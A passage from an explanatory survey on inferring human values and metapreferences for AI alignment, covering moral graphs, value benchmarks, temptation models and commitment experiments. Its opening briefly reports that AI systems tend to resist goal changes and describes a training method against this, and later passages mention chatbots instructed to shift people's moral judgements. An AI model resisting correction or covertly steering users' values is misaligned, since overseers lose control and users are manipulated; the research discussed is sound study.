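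The posts that develop recursive quantilizers report no working programs or experiments. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), which is not part of Demski's agenda, tests a narrower idea. An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal. The method removes this reason by training the system on how well each action would have served its original goal if the system had rejected all updates, so it gains nothing by resisting one. In simple navigation puzzles and with language models writing code, the trained systems accepted shutdown and new goals, and still performed well when no update came. The method makes it easier for users to change a system's goal, but they still have to know what the new goal should be.

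## Asking people which of their values they endorse

Demski's system would accept feedback at every level, but few people say which of their desires they endorse unless someone asks. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a language model interview 500 Americans about what matters to them, then asked the same people which values were wiser than others. They combined the answers into what they call a moral graph. They intend it as an "alignment target", a data structure that developers can turn into a training objective for a language model.

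### From a slogan to a values card

Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, the method defines values narrowly, as criteria that a person uses in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with a close friend may want it to be open and to be intimate enough for a proper talk. Only the second criterion reflects something the person cares about for its own sake.

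Klingefjord and colleagues ask people what they pay attention to when they choose. They keep the answers that the person regards as part of living well, and drop those that are only a means to something else. A "values card" lists these answers with a title and a short summary. The cards can show differences between values that share a name. Three of the paper's sample cards could go under "honesty", but one is about the strength of the evidence for a claim, another is about how a listener might misunderstand it, and the third is about whether speakers feel their words are true to themselves.

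GPT-4 conducts the interviews. It presents a difficult question that someone might ask ChatGPT and asks what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. People tend to answer with rules or slogans, so GPT-4 can follow up by asking what the person attends to in similar choices, what good thing the rule protects, when they have lived by the value themselves, or whom they admire for living by it. It then drafts a card, which the person can revise.

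In an interview like this, the phone user might start by saying that people need more willpower. If GPT-4 asked about an evening they were glad about, they might remember noticing that they were tired and that their partner wanted to talk. A card listing those two things would give an assistant something definite to look for, without mentioning willpower or videos.

### Which value is wiser?

The cards alone don't determine what a model should do when two values conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues reject a vote because they think values depend on circumstances and improve as people learn, and a vote would favour the average. They ask instead which values are wiser. By their definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in some context if they no longer need B there once they have learned to choose by A. A might clarify what was important about B, or balance B against other things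 that matter.

To collect these judgements, GPT-4 groups related cards and writes short stories about fictional people who move from one value to another. In one story, the narrator moves from "inspiring discipline" to "igniting curiosity". The narrator wanted discipline to foster achievement and personal growth, and comes to see that curiosity can be a stronger motive for both. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. If a majority says yes, the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the context. Participants found no such step between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. Someone who moves between those two has decided that something else matters, rather than come to understand the same thing better.

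To choose a value for each context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value with a high score of its own. In a standard version,

score(v) = 0.15 + 0.85 · Σ score(u)/n(u),

where the sum runs over every value u with an arrow to v, and n(u) is the number of arrows leaving u. Suppose two values each have one arrow, pointing to A, and A has one arrow, pointing to D. The first two values score 0.15 each, A scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.405, and D scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.405 ≈ 0.494. D wins although A has more arrows pointing to it. People who judged A wiser than the first two values have in effect supported D, even if they never compared A with D. This makes sense only if wisdom is transitive, so that D is also wiser than whatever A improved on. Klingefjord and colleagues found some support for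 this over a single step and say it needs more research.

### The trial with 500 Americans

The sample matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three questions to discuss. In the first, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he sits at his computer and refuses to do his homework. The third is what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. The median participant finished the whole process in 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. After duplicates were merged, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle.

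| What participants reported | Share |
|---|---|
| The process represented them well | 89.1% |
| Their value ended up in a fair position in the graph | 89% |
| The merged version of their card represented them well | 95% |
| They learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |
| They gained respect for the other participants | 75.2% |

Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two comparison studies, with 300 people each, on Pol.is, a platform where people submit statements and vote on them. The moral graph did better on every relevant survey question. They also looked for signs that the process brings out expertise. In 60 of the conversations about abortion, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "informed autonomy", came up in 22% of them, or about 13. As votes accumulated, it rose to the top when values were ranked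 by PageRank but slipped slightly when they were ranked by direct votes. The result is promising, but it concerns one value in one scenario.

An appendix to the paper overstates the 89% fairness result by describing it as the share of participants who endorsed the winning value over their own. The survey showed people their own value between one that others judged wiser and one that others judged less wise, and asked whether that position was fair. People can accept a result as fair and still disagree with it, as voters on the losing side often do.

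In the published transcript of an interview conducted by GPT-4, the participant begins by calling abortion murder and ends with a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objects that this should apply only to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. GPT-4 replies that the card is specific to this participant and would not guide ChatGPT's interactions with all users. This reply is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the exercise, which was to build a shared graph for steering a model that everyone uses. The participant finally agrees, "but only with fellow Christians", and GPT-4 thanks them without offering a revised card. The interview got beyond the opening slogan, but the card left out a condition that the participant had stated three times.

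### Wisdom in general and wishes about oneself

A judgement that one value is wiser than another is not quite a metapreference. It ranks two ways anyone might choose in a given situation, while the phone user's metapreference, in Jeffrey's notation, ranks two states of their own mind. The definition of "wiser" is about the person's own choices, but the trial's questions were about a stranger in a story. The interviews were about what ChatGPT should attend to, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a language model may differ from the best values for a person.

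A person can make either judgement without the other. The phone user might agree that someone who stops trying to keep up with every new video has become wiser, but not want to change. Or they might wish they didn't want the videos because they have exams next month, without thinking that people who enjoy videos at midnight lack wisdom.

The man who was raised to think of rest as laziness might call a character wiser for learning to enjoy a Sunday in the garden, while still wishing he had no desire to do the same. The question about a stranger may be the better guide for him because it lets him consider the desire without the guilt. The moral graph is closer to Sen's metarankings, which can order rankings from more to less moral, than to Frankfurt's second-order volitions.

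Judgements about wisdom in general may be the right data for a model that serves the public. But a personal assistant that has to decide whether to keep an app locked needs data on whether its user wants to become like the person in the story, and on which desires the user disowns. Values cards record only what people care about, so a graph built from the phone user's interviews could include the value of a restful evening but not the craving that competes with it.

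### Are preferences the wrong material?

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make the moral graph part of a broader argument in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They want AI systems and the institutions around them, such as companies, markets and regulators, to be jointly aligned with what people value. They argue that neither preference orderings nor ordinary text can represent values well enough for this. All three people who introduced the moral graph co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent assessment.

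A preference ordering can record that someone puts their career before their relationships, but not whether they do so from ambition or social pressure. It cannot distinguish compulsive scrolling from a love of short films. It also omits reasons, so even a society's rejection of slavery looks like an arbitrary change of taste. Text can include reasons, but it has no fixed structure. An instruction to "be helpful" does not settle what a model should do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, and a list of principles can include slogans as easily as values.

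Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what counts as a value as grammar restricts what counts as a sentence. Designers could require a value to be part of living well, to have a basis in real practices, or to remain useful from many points of view. They could also require it to improve on an earlier value. When honesty conflicts with tact, for example, a more comprehensive value such as respect for the other person might explain when each should come first. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

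They discuss metapreferences as one of several attempts to repair the preference framework, along with correcting preferences for bias and ignoring choices made under addiction. They object that each repair relies on judgements from outside the framework, such as what counts as being fully informed or which conditions disqualify a choice. Choosing which questions to ask also takes outside judgement, because a machine could ask about infinitely many comparisons. To find out whether someone values integrity, it might ask about keeping a promise under pressure, but only if it already had some concept of integrity.

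Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether satisfying preferences should be the goal. In their view, people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so preferences are not basic. They would have all stakeholders negotiate and agree on the standards of a good assistant, which the assistant would then follow.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment. Most of the papers leave values undefined and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. The sample may exaggerate this reliance, since the reviewers drew it from papers that cite four influential works, among them *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

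A defender of metapreferences can accept much of this criticism, since a bare ranking of rankings contains no more reasons than a single ranking does. But people can give reasons for their metapreferences, as when the phone user says "I wish I didn't want the videos, because I'm short with everyone the next day". Demski's system is meant to learn from such remarks.

Thick models of value also rely on outside judgements, so this weakness is not specific to metapreferences. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that any method of inferring values from behaviour needs normative assumptions, and in thick models these are part of the definition of a value. Thick models also rely on something close to endorsement. A values card includes a criterion only if the person considers attending to it part of living well, which is a judgement about how they choose. The moral graph therefore still has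 a second layer, but its designers decide its form.

The standards of a good assistant would settle some cases without any metapreferences. They might, for example, require the assistant to warn the user before locking an app. But what the assistant should do at half past midnight depends partly on whether the user disowns the craving, so it would still have to find that out.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) offers another defence, which concerns when to ask. It treats "reflective endorsement" as a metapreference and judges a whole course of events τ by the person's preferences θ at a later time T:

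J(τ) = D(τ; θ_T).

D is high if the person would then prefer some readily available alternative, and low if they still stand by what happened. A policy is admissible only if D meets a constraint. This constraint gives the phone user's judgement the next morning priority over the wish for one more video, but the designers have to choose T. The user might regret the whole evening at seven the next morning, and might not remember it a year later. A system could also satisfy the constraint by changing the person's preferences, which is a separate problem.

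### Can models tell endorsed values from wants?

Interviews would matter less if models could pick out endorsed values from ordinary choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine language models could do this. Following Frankfurt, it describes deep values as things people "want to want" and shallow preferences as things people simply want.

Each model first saw 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a deep value always went with a shallow feature. For instance, a user might always prefer an option that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The test then swapped the pairing, so the model had to predict whether the user would follow the value or the style. Over 12,000 test questions for each model, the average model chose the deep value 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Explicitly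 instructing models to generalise from the deep value raised the rate somewhat, but it stayed below chance.

The earlier choices fit both explanations equally well, so the low score doesn't show that the models misread the evidence. Preferring the deep value is a normative assumption, and the test shows that the models do not make it by default.

People did better at telling the two categories apart. On a scale from −2 (deep) to +2 (shallow), they gave deep values an average of −0.98 and shallow preferences 0.34. Excluding neutral ratings, the raters were right 70% of the time overall, and 90% when the researchers counted only the shallow preferences they had selected for the benchmark. But the raters were classifying kinds of preference, not reporting their own second-order desires. The deep values are moral duties and social values. A preference for formal language counts as shallow, even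 for a new judge who wants to become more formal.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses dialogue with a language model to help each user work out their values and express them in a form that can guide an AI system. This approach is based on the view that people often form preferences by reflecting, and do not have them ready to report.

In *AI and My Values* (2026), a model infers a person's values from casual chats, and the person then examines the results in a 90-minute interview. They explore a map of their topics, see responses from an AI persona, and compare charts of their values before learning which chart is which. Correcting a description of oneself is easier than writing one from scratch, but the model's description may influence the correction.

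### How far to trust the answers

People may not know what they endorse, and their answers can depend on the wording and order of the questions. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers secretly replace the option a person chose with one they rejected. Many people do not notice, and some explain why they chose the option they had in fact rejected.

This complicates one of the moral graph's best results. When a participant's new card closely matched an existing one, the participant was shown the existing card, which came from someone else's interview. Of these participants, 95% said the card represented them well. The matching may have been very accurate, or people may readily accept a well-written statement after talking about their values with the system that offers it. Showing some participants a card that does not match their interview would help distinguish these explanations.

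Short written answers can leave it unclear what people value. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 responses in which people from 75 countries wrote a few sentences of instructions for an AI system. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and no other value came up in more than a quarter. But some people who asked for truthfulness wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. When two people coded the same sample for the values it expressed, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

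Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat these answers as "top of mind" and not deeply reflective, partly because the median respondent spent only 13 minutes on about 20 questions. The moral graph's participants took a median of 15 minutes. Their interviews with GPT-4 could clear up ambiguities that a short answer leaves open, but the participants had little time to reflect, and much depended on GPT-4's questions.

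The interviewer can also unintentionally change what people report. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, divided 200 US adults into four equal groups. In each of three rounds, participants read a real dilemma, wrote advice for the person facing it, and rated from 1 to 6 how closely each of 19 short descriptions of people matched them. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their individual ratings, so that people who rated everything highly would not distort the results. They then compared personal values, such as achievement, with social ones, such as tradition and concern for others.

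In the second round, three of the groups discussed the dilemma with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash for up to ten minutes. The instructions told the models to support the person's reasoning, and forbade them to advocate values or recommend a decision. The fourth group read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma. If μ is a group's average score for personal over social values, the effect of the conversation is

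(μ_chat,2 − μ_chat,1) − (μ_text,2 − μ_text,1),

where the numbers refer to the rounds. The three chat groups moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the group that only read, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the third round, with a new dilemma and no AI, the difference was close to zero. What people thought of the model did not predict how far they moved, so asking them whether an interviewer seemed fair is unlikely to reveal its influence.

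Values cards are produced from a conversation with a model, when an effect like this would be strongest. Rahman and colleagues do not show that people's earlier ratings were truer, and their models were discussing dilemmas, not interviewing people about their values. They also did not measure metapreferences, which might be easier or harder to change. But if the phone user has disowned the videos in a conversation with the assistant, it would be sensible to ask the user again a few days later, without repeating the conversation.

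Waiting may not remove the effects of deliberate influence. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements had effects for two weeks, while neutral chats had none.

The stories in the moral graph fall between neutral discussion and deliberate persuasion, because GPT-4 writes each one to make the change of values look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by writing two stories for the same pair of values, one for each direction of change, and showing them to different participants. If most readers of each story said the character became wiser, their answers would reflect GPT-4's storytelling skill more than the values themselves.

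## Detecting temptation and limited planning in choices

What people say they endorse can shift with the wording of a question or the interviewer's manner. Choices also provide some evidence of inner conflict, because certain patterns make little sense for someone acting on one stable set of wants. If designers include temptation or short-sightedness in the model of how a person plans, a learner can recognise these patterns and allow for them. Most models that do this contain no metapreference, though it is easy to interpret them as if they did.

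### Preferences that reverse as a reward gets closer

People usually care less about a reward the longer they have to wait for it. In hyperbolic discounting,

present value = value / (1 + k × delay),

where k measures impatience. Suppose that k is 1, with delays in days, and that a person can have either a reward worth 5 on day 3 or one worth 10 on day 6.

| Judged on | 5 on day 3 | 10 on day 6 |
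|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| Day 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Day 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Day 3 | 5 | 2.5 |

On day 0 the person prefers to wait for the larger reward. After day 1 they prefer the smaller one, although neither reward has changed. Many people show this pattern with money. They prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later they take $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

Geometric discounting, in which each day of waiting reduces a reward's value by the same fraction, doesn't cause reversals because three extra days count the same whether they start now or next month. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove that this is the only rule based on delay alone under which people never change their plans, because plans stay fixed only if today's weights for future days are proportional to tomorrow's. Their proof extends a 1955 result by the economist Robert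 Strotz. A rule that also depends on the date can meet this condition in other ways, such as by counting every day equally until a fixed deadline and nothing after it.

Short-sighted planning can also go wrong without any temptation. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the present step and the next one. It can collect a reward of 1/2 now, or wait one step for 2/3, two steps for 3/4, and so on. At every step it decides to wait once more, so it never collects anything.

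People differ in whether they foresee their own reversals. On day 0, a naive person expects to wait for the 10 because they assume they will still prefer it on day 3. A sophisticated person knows that they will take the 5. If someone offers to remove the earlier reward, the naive person sees no point in accepting, while the sophisticated person would give up as much as 0.18 in present value to accept, the difference between 1.43 and 1.25. By day 2, even the sophisticated person would refuse the offer.

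The phone user's morning requests for a lock suggest sophistication. A naive person would wake up tired, resolve to do better and leave the app unlocked. But neither type needs a metapreference, since the sophisticated person is only acting on their present preference for the 10.

### A walk past the donut store

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built these two types into a learner. Their motivating case is someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit.

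The main example is a person walking to lunch on a small map with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two identical branches of a Donut Store. One branch is close to the starting point, and the other is slightly further away, on the shortest route to the cafe. Alice takes the shortest route towards the cafe but turns in at the second donut branch. A perfect planner would never do this, because someone who wanted donuts would go to the nearer branch and someone who wanted the cafe would keep walking. Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the second branch.

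Naive discounting explains Alice's walk, which also puts bounds on how much she values the cafe. Suppose a donut is worth 5 and k is 1, with delays in minutes. The nearer branch is two minutes away, the further one three and the cafe six. When Alice sets out, the nearer branch has a present value of 5/3 ≈ 1.67, so she heads for the cafe only if it is worth more than 1.67 × 7 ≈ 11.7. At the door of the further branch, the cafe is still three minutes away, so she gives in only if it is worth less than 5 × 4 = 20. The cafe must therefore be worth between 11.7 and 20 to her. If Beth is sophisticated and her detour takes eight minutes, the cafe must be worth between 15 and 20 to her. Below 15 she would have gone to the nearer branch, and above 20 she could have walked past the donuts without giving in.

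The published model also gives each meal an immediate and a delayed value, so that a donut can be pleasant to eat and unpleasant afterwards. The two types of person differ in one step of the calculation. The value of taking action a in situation s, imagined at a delay d, is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + k·d) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)],

where s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. A naive planner imagines choosing a′ with the patience that distance gives, using a delay of d + 1. A sophisticated planner imagines choosing it with a delay of zero, as they will when the moment comes. Both then act according to the Boltzmann rule, so a better action is more likely but never certain.

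The learner does not know in advance which type of person it is watching. It considers many possible people, who differ in how they value the restaurants, which ones they believe are open, how impatient and how erratic they are, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or do not discount at all. Bayes' rule then gives

P(person | walk) ∝ P(walk | person) · P(person).

Before the walk, the learner treats every value within fixed limits as equally likely. Afterwards, its conclusions about what the walker values depend on how she makes choices. If Alice is naive, the cafe's value must lie in a certain range, but if she is merely erratic, her walk shows little about its value. When the Noodle Shop is closed, Beth's walk has another explanation that doesn't involve temptation, since she may have gone there for noodles, found it shut and settled for the cafe.

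Alice and Beth are invented, so they have no true preferences to check the model against. Evans and colleagues instead compared the model with the judgements of people who saw the same maps. In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants, and had seen two earlier walks that suggested the walker liked the cafe. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice's walk and to avoiding temptation for Beth's, ahead of explanations such as a wish for variety.

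In the second experiment, 31 people explained Alice's walk in their own words and 40 explained Beth's. Participants had seen no earlier walks, and the walker might be misinformed. Their most common explanations included ordinary preferences and false beliefs, such as not knowing about the nearer donut branch. The three most likely explanations for each walk were the same in the model as among participants. Temptation ranked below false beliefs and preferences in both cases. In the model, this is because temptation produces these walks only within a narrow range of values.

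The third experiment tested whether temptation changes what an observer infers about preferences. Fifty people saw someone choose the Donut Store twice and the cafe once, taking the same detour as Beth. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the cafe, and 54% of the participants agreed. A model that leaves out time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the detour as an accident.

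This last result is weaker than it looks, because the participants may have been evenly split. The paper gives a 95% margin of 7 percentage points for the 54%, but the usual formula for 50 yes-or-no answers gives about 14, and either margin includes 50%. The experiment still shows that people don't simply count choices, since a simple count would favour the donuts. More generally, agreement with human judges shows only that a model shares people's normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues say finding another standard of comparison is a priority.

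Their model includes a bias but no metapreference. It treats the undiscounted values as the person's real preferences and impatience as an obstacle to them. It does not represent the smoker's wish to quit. If Alice thought of her cafe lunches as a pose and of the donuts as her true self, the model could not represent this and would still treat the cafe as her real preference.

### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

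Designers who build a single bias into a planner may choose the wrong one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline, having underestimated the work. A learner that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant acting on that inference could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

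Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They trained a neural network to predict a person's actions from a map and a reward function. They could then infer the person's rewards by adjusting the reward function until the predicted actions matched the observed ones. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, both of their methods assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and each adds a further assumption. The first method assumes that the rewards are known for some tasks. It learns the planner from 7,000 of these, then infers the rewards in 1,000 others. The second method has no known rewards and assumes that people are nearly optimal. It trains the network to imitate perfect planners, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's actions.

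The tests used simulated people who moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a positive or negative reward. Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning perfectly with the rewards it had inferred and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this earned. The table gives some of the results as percentages. The "noisy" people choose by the Boltzmann rule, and the last row is an average over 12 kinds of simulated people, including overconfident and short-sighted ones.

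| Simulated person | Network, assumes perfect choice | Network, assumes Boltzmann choice | Learns planner from known rewards | Learns planner, starting near perfect | Exact planner, assumes near-perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Noisy naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Noisy sophisticated | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
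| Average | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one when both approaches used a network. But a network only approximates good planning, which reduces performance. When the simulated person chose perfectly, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum, while the two learning methods earned 86.9% and 86.2%. The paper's appendix gives 88.5% for the version of the second method described in the main text. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximation is much larger than the benefit of learning biases, and they recommend combining data with what is already known about human biases.

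The full results are more favourable to learning than this conclusion suggests. The exact planner did well with people who were tempted but otherwise reliable, and badly with people who were also noisy. For the noisy naive person, it earned less than half as much as the first learning method. It also averaged less than both learning methods, so the loss from using a crude planner has to be weighed against the loss from using a precise but mistaken one.

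The second method depends heavily on its starting point. Without the initial training on perfect planners, it earned 2.6% of the maximum. This failure illustrates the impossibility theorem, because the network has no other basis for assuming that people seek rewards instead of avoiding them. The near-optimal assumption suits these grids, where even a tempted person may eventually reach the best square. But the phone user goes to bed late on 27 nights out of 30, and a learner that starts from the same assumption would probably conclude that the user wants the videos.

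A bias can also make a person's preferences easier to learn if the learner has the right model of it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a perfect planner moves away from a dangerous hole whatever the rewards on the other side are, so an observer can't learn which reward they prefer. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, revealing their preference. Similarly, the learner can infer from Alice's lapse that the cafe is worth between about two and four donuts to her. If a perfect planner had gone to the cafe, the learner could only have inferred that it was worth more than one donut.

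Like an assumed planner, a learned planner does not represent metapreferences separately. It divides the causes of behaviour into rewards and everything else. If the phone user's wish not to want the videos affects what they do, the network has to treat that effect as part of the reward or part of the bias.

### Choosing the menu before the meal

In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) study choices between menus, rather than the choices between outcomes discussed so far. For example, a person chooses a restaurant in the morning, before they are hungry, and then a meal from its menu at lunchtime. Someone who wants to eat healthily and knows they will crave a hamburger may pick a vegetarian restaurant. That choice can reveal a temptation that isn't evident from what they eat for lunch.

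The model gives each meal x two numbers. The first, u(x), is its value to a person who has committed to it in advance, and the second, v(x), is its pull at lunchtime. A menu A is worth

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

with each maximum taken over the meals on the menu. At lunchtime the person picks the meal with the highest u + v, which is a compromise between their plan and their craving. The cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting meal and the one they pick.

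Suppose salad has a u of 3 and a v of 0, and a burger has a u of 1 and a v of 1.

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of menu | Meal chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 3 | 0 | 3 | Salad |
| Salad and burger | 3 | 1 | 2 | Salad |
| Burger only | 2 | 1 | 1 | Burger |

The person eats salad whether or not there is a burger on the menu, but having to resist the burger lowers the mixed menu's value by 1, so they would rather go to the restaurant that only serves salad. A flat chooser judges a menu by its best item, so they would be indifferent between the salad-only menu and the mixed one. An observer who saw only what the two people ate for lunch could not tell them apart. If the burger's v were 3 instead, its total of 4 would exceed the salad's 3, and the person would eat the burger. The mixed menu would then be worth 4 − 3 = 1, the same as a menu with only the burger.

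Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person's choices among menus fit this formula exactly when they satisfy four conditions. Three are standard in the theory of choice under risk. The fourth, Set Betweenness, requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. For someone who feels no temptation, the combined menu would be as good as A. Under Set Betweenness, extra options can make a menu worse, but only through the single most tempting one.

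They also show how to measure a meal's temptation. They start with a menu on which the person resists the burger, and replace the burger with a gamble that gives a burger nine times out of ten and a cake otherwise. If the burger has a v of 1 and the cake has a v of 2, the gamble has a v of 1.1, and the menu's value falls from 2 to 1.9. Dividing the drop of 0.1 by the 10% chance of cake gives 1, which is how much more tempting the cake is than the burger. This method requires a lot of data, because the observer has to know how the person ranks menus of gambles as well as menus of meals.

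In return, the observer can learn how strong a craving is compared with a plan, which Armstrong's synthesis needs and has no ready way to obtain. If a person sometimes resists a temptation and doing so takes effort, their menu choices put u and v on a common scale. Multiplying both by the same number changes nothing, but multiplying only one of them would change the predictions, so it is meaningful to say that the burger's extra pull is half as large as the salad's advantage. For someone who always gives in, u and v have no common scale, and the observer cannot tell from any menu choice how strong the craving is compared with the plan. The phone user resists on only three nights out of 30, so the record is close to this uninformative case.

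Gul and Pesendorfer's model differs from hyperbolic discounting in how it describes the conflict. In models following Strotz, the person's preferences change between morning and lunchtime, and committing in advance lets the earlier self constrain the later one. Removing an option then helps one self and hurts the other, and the theory doesn't determine whether the person is better off. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the person has a single set of preferences over menus all day, so removing a temptation clearly helps. When the person always gives in, however, the two accounts imply the same behaviour. Menu choices can distinguish them only if a person wants the salad-only restaurant even though they expect to order salad anyway, because a sophisticated discounter with that expectation would gain nothing from the restriction.

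Both u and v rank meals, so neither represents a metapreference. A person might prefer the salad-only menu because they disown their craving for the burger, or only because they find it unpleasant to sit next to a burger they aren't going to eat. In either case, u and v are the same. The model also excludes one of the best-known examples of a metapreference, Frankfurt's doctor, who would like to feel an addict's craving without acting on it. If having a drug within reach produces the craving, the doctor prefers having it available and refusing it to not having it available. Set Betweenness rules out this preference because it assumes that a temptation can only make a person worse off.

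Economists have relaxed the model in several directions. Gul and Pesendorfer mention that temptations might add up. A person could then cope with either a burger or a cake on the menu but struggle with both, which would make the combined menu worse than a menu with only one of them. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that Set Betweenness rules out plausible kinds of temptation. One of their alternative conditions is that, for any menu, the person would be at least as happy committing to some item on it as keeping the whole menu. This describes someone who gains nothing from keeping their options open, so it would not suit the phone user on a night when their father is in hospital and the evening's plans depend on a call.

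In *Uphill Self-Control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2009), each extra unit of resistance takes more effort than the last. This can make choices depend on options that nobody takes. Suppose the effort subtracted from u is the square of the gap in v. When the menu has only salad and a burger, salad is worth 3 − 1 = 2 and the burger 1, so the person eats salad. Now add a cake with a u of −1 and a v of 2. Salad falls to 3 − 4 = −1 and the burger to 1 − 1 = 0, while the cake is worth −1, so the person orders the burger as a compromise. If the cake is on the menu on Tuesday but not Monday, a flat learner would record a preference for salad over the burger on Monday and the reverse on Tuesday, and would treat the difference as random.

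### What people reveal when they commit

An evening with the lock is like the salad-only restaurant because it leaves sleep as the only option. On Gul and Pesendorfer's account, the phone user's 27 requests show that the videos tempt them. This inference depends on why people make commitment choices, and experiments give it mixed support.

The economist Séverine Toussaert tested the model in a laboratory experiment published in 2018. Participants did a tedious task during which they could be tempted to read a story. They first ranked menus with and without access to the story, and a random draw then decided which menu they faced, so some people had the story available even though they would have preferred not to. Between a quarter and a third of participants ranked the menus as people with costly self-control would, and almost all of those who then faced the story resisted it, as they had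 expected. Hyperbolic discounting does not explain why people who expected to resist would want the story out of reach.

In a field experiment in the Philippines published in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered bank customers a savings account that they could not draw on until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 28% of those offered it opened one. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions about money reversed with the delay were more likely to open one, as one would expect if some of them foresaw their reversals.

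The gym study in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) gives more reason for doubt. The researchers offered people contracts that restricted their later options or penalised them for missing a target, with no financial benefit for meeting it. Many people took contracts to go to the gym more often, and they did exercise more. But about half of these people also took contracts to go less often. Someone might need help to exercise more, or conceivably less, but it is hard to see how the same person could need both.

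One explanation is that people find it hard to value an unfamiliar contract and accept some offers more or less at random. If everyone tossed a coin over each contract, half of those who accepted the first kind would also accept the second. The increase in exercise does not rule this out, since a penalty gives people a reason to go to the gym whatever made them sign. Some may also have wanted to please the experimenters, or felt that a sensible person would agree to a target.

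People may also sign penalty contracts because they overestimate how well they will stick to them. These contracts leave the tempting option open but make it more expensive, so a person who signs and then stays at home has given in to temptation and also pays a fine. Carrera and colleagues found that making people more aware of their own inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts. In the simple theory it should increase demand, because only people who foresee a lapse have a reason to guard against it. The researchers also measured people's actual and perceived inconsistency in a separate task, and neither measure was closely related to who took a contract.

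A few requests for a lock are therefore weak evidence of temptation, especially if the lock is free. The phone user's assistant could test the requests by charging a small price for the lock, or by occasionally offering the reverse, such as a fine for going to bed before midnight. If the user accepts the fine too, the requests may only show that they tend to say yes in the morning. If they refuse the fine and keep paying for the lock, temptation becomes a much better explanation. Even then, their choices would not show whether they disown wanting the videos.

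### Why longer sessions can mean unhappier users

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show what happens when a company ignores temptation. They assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away.

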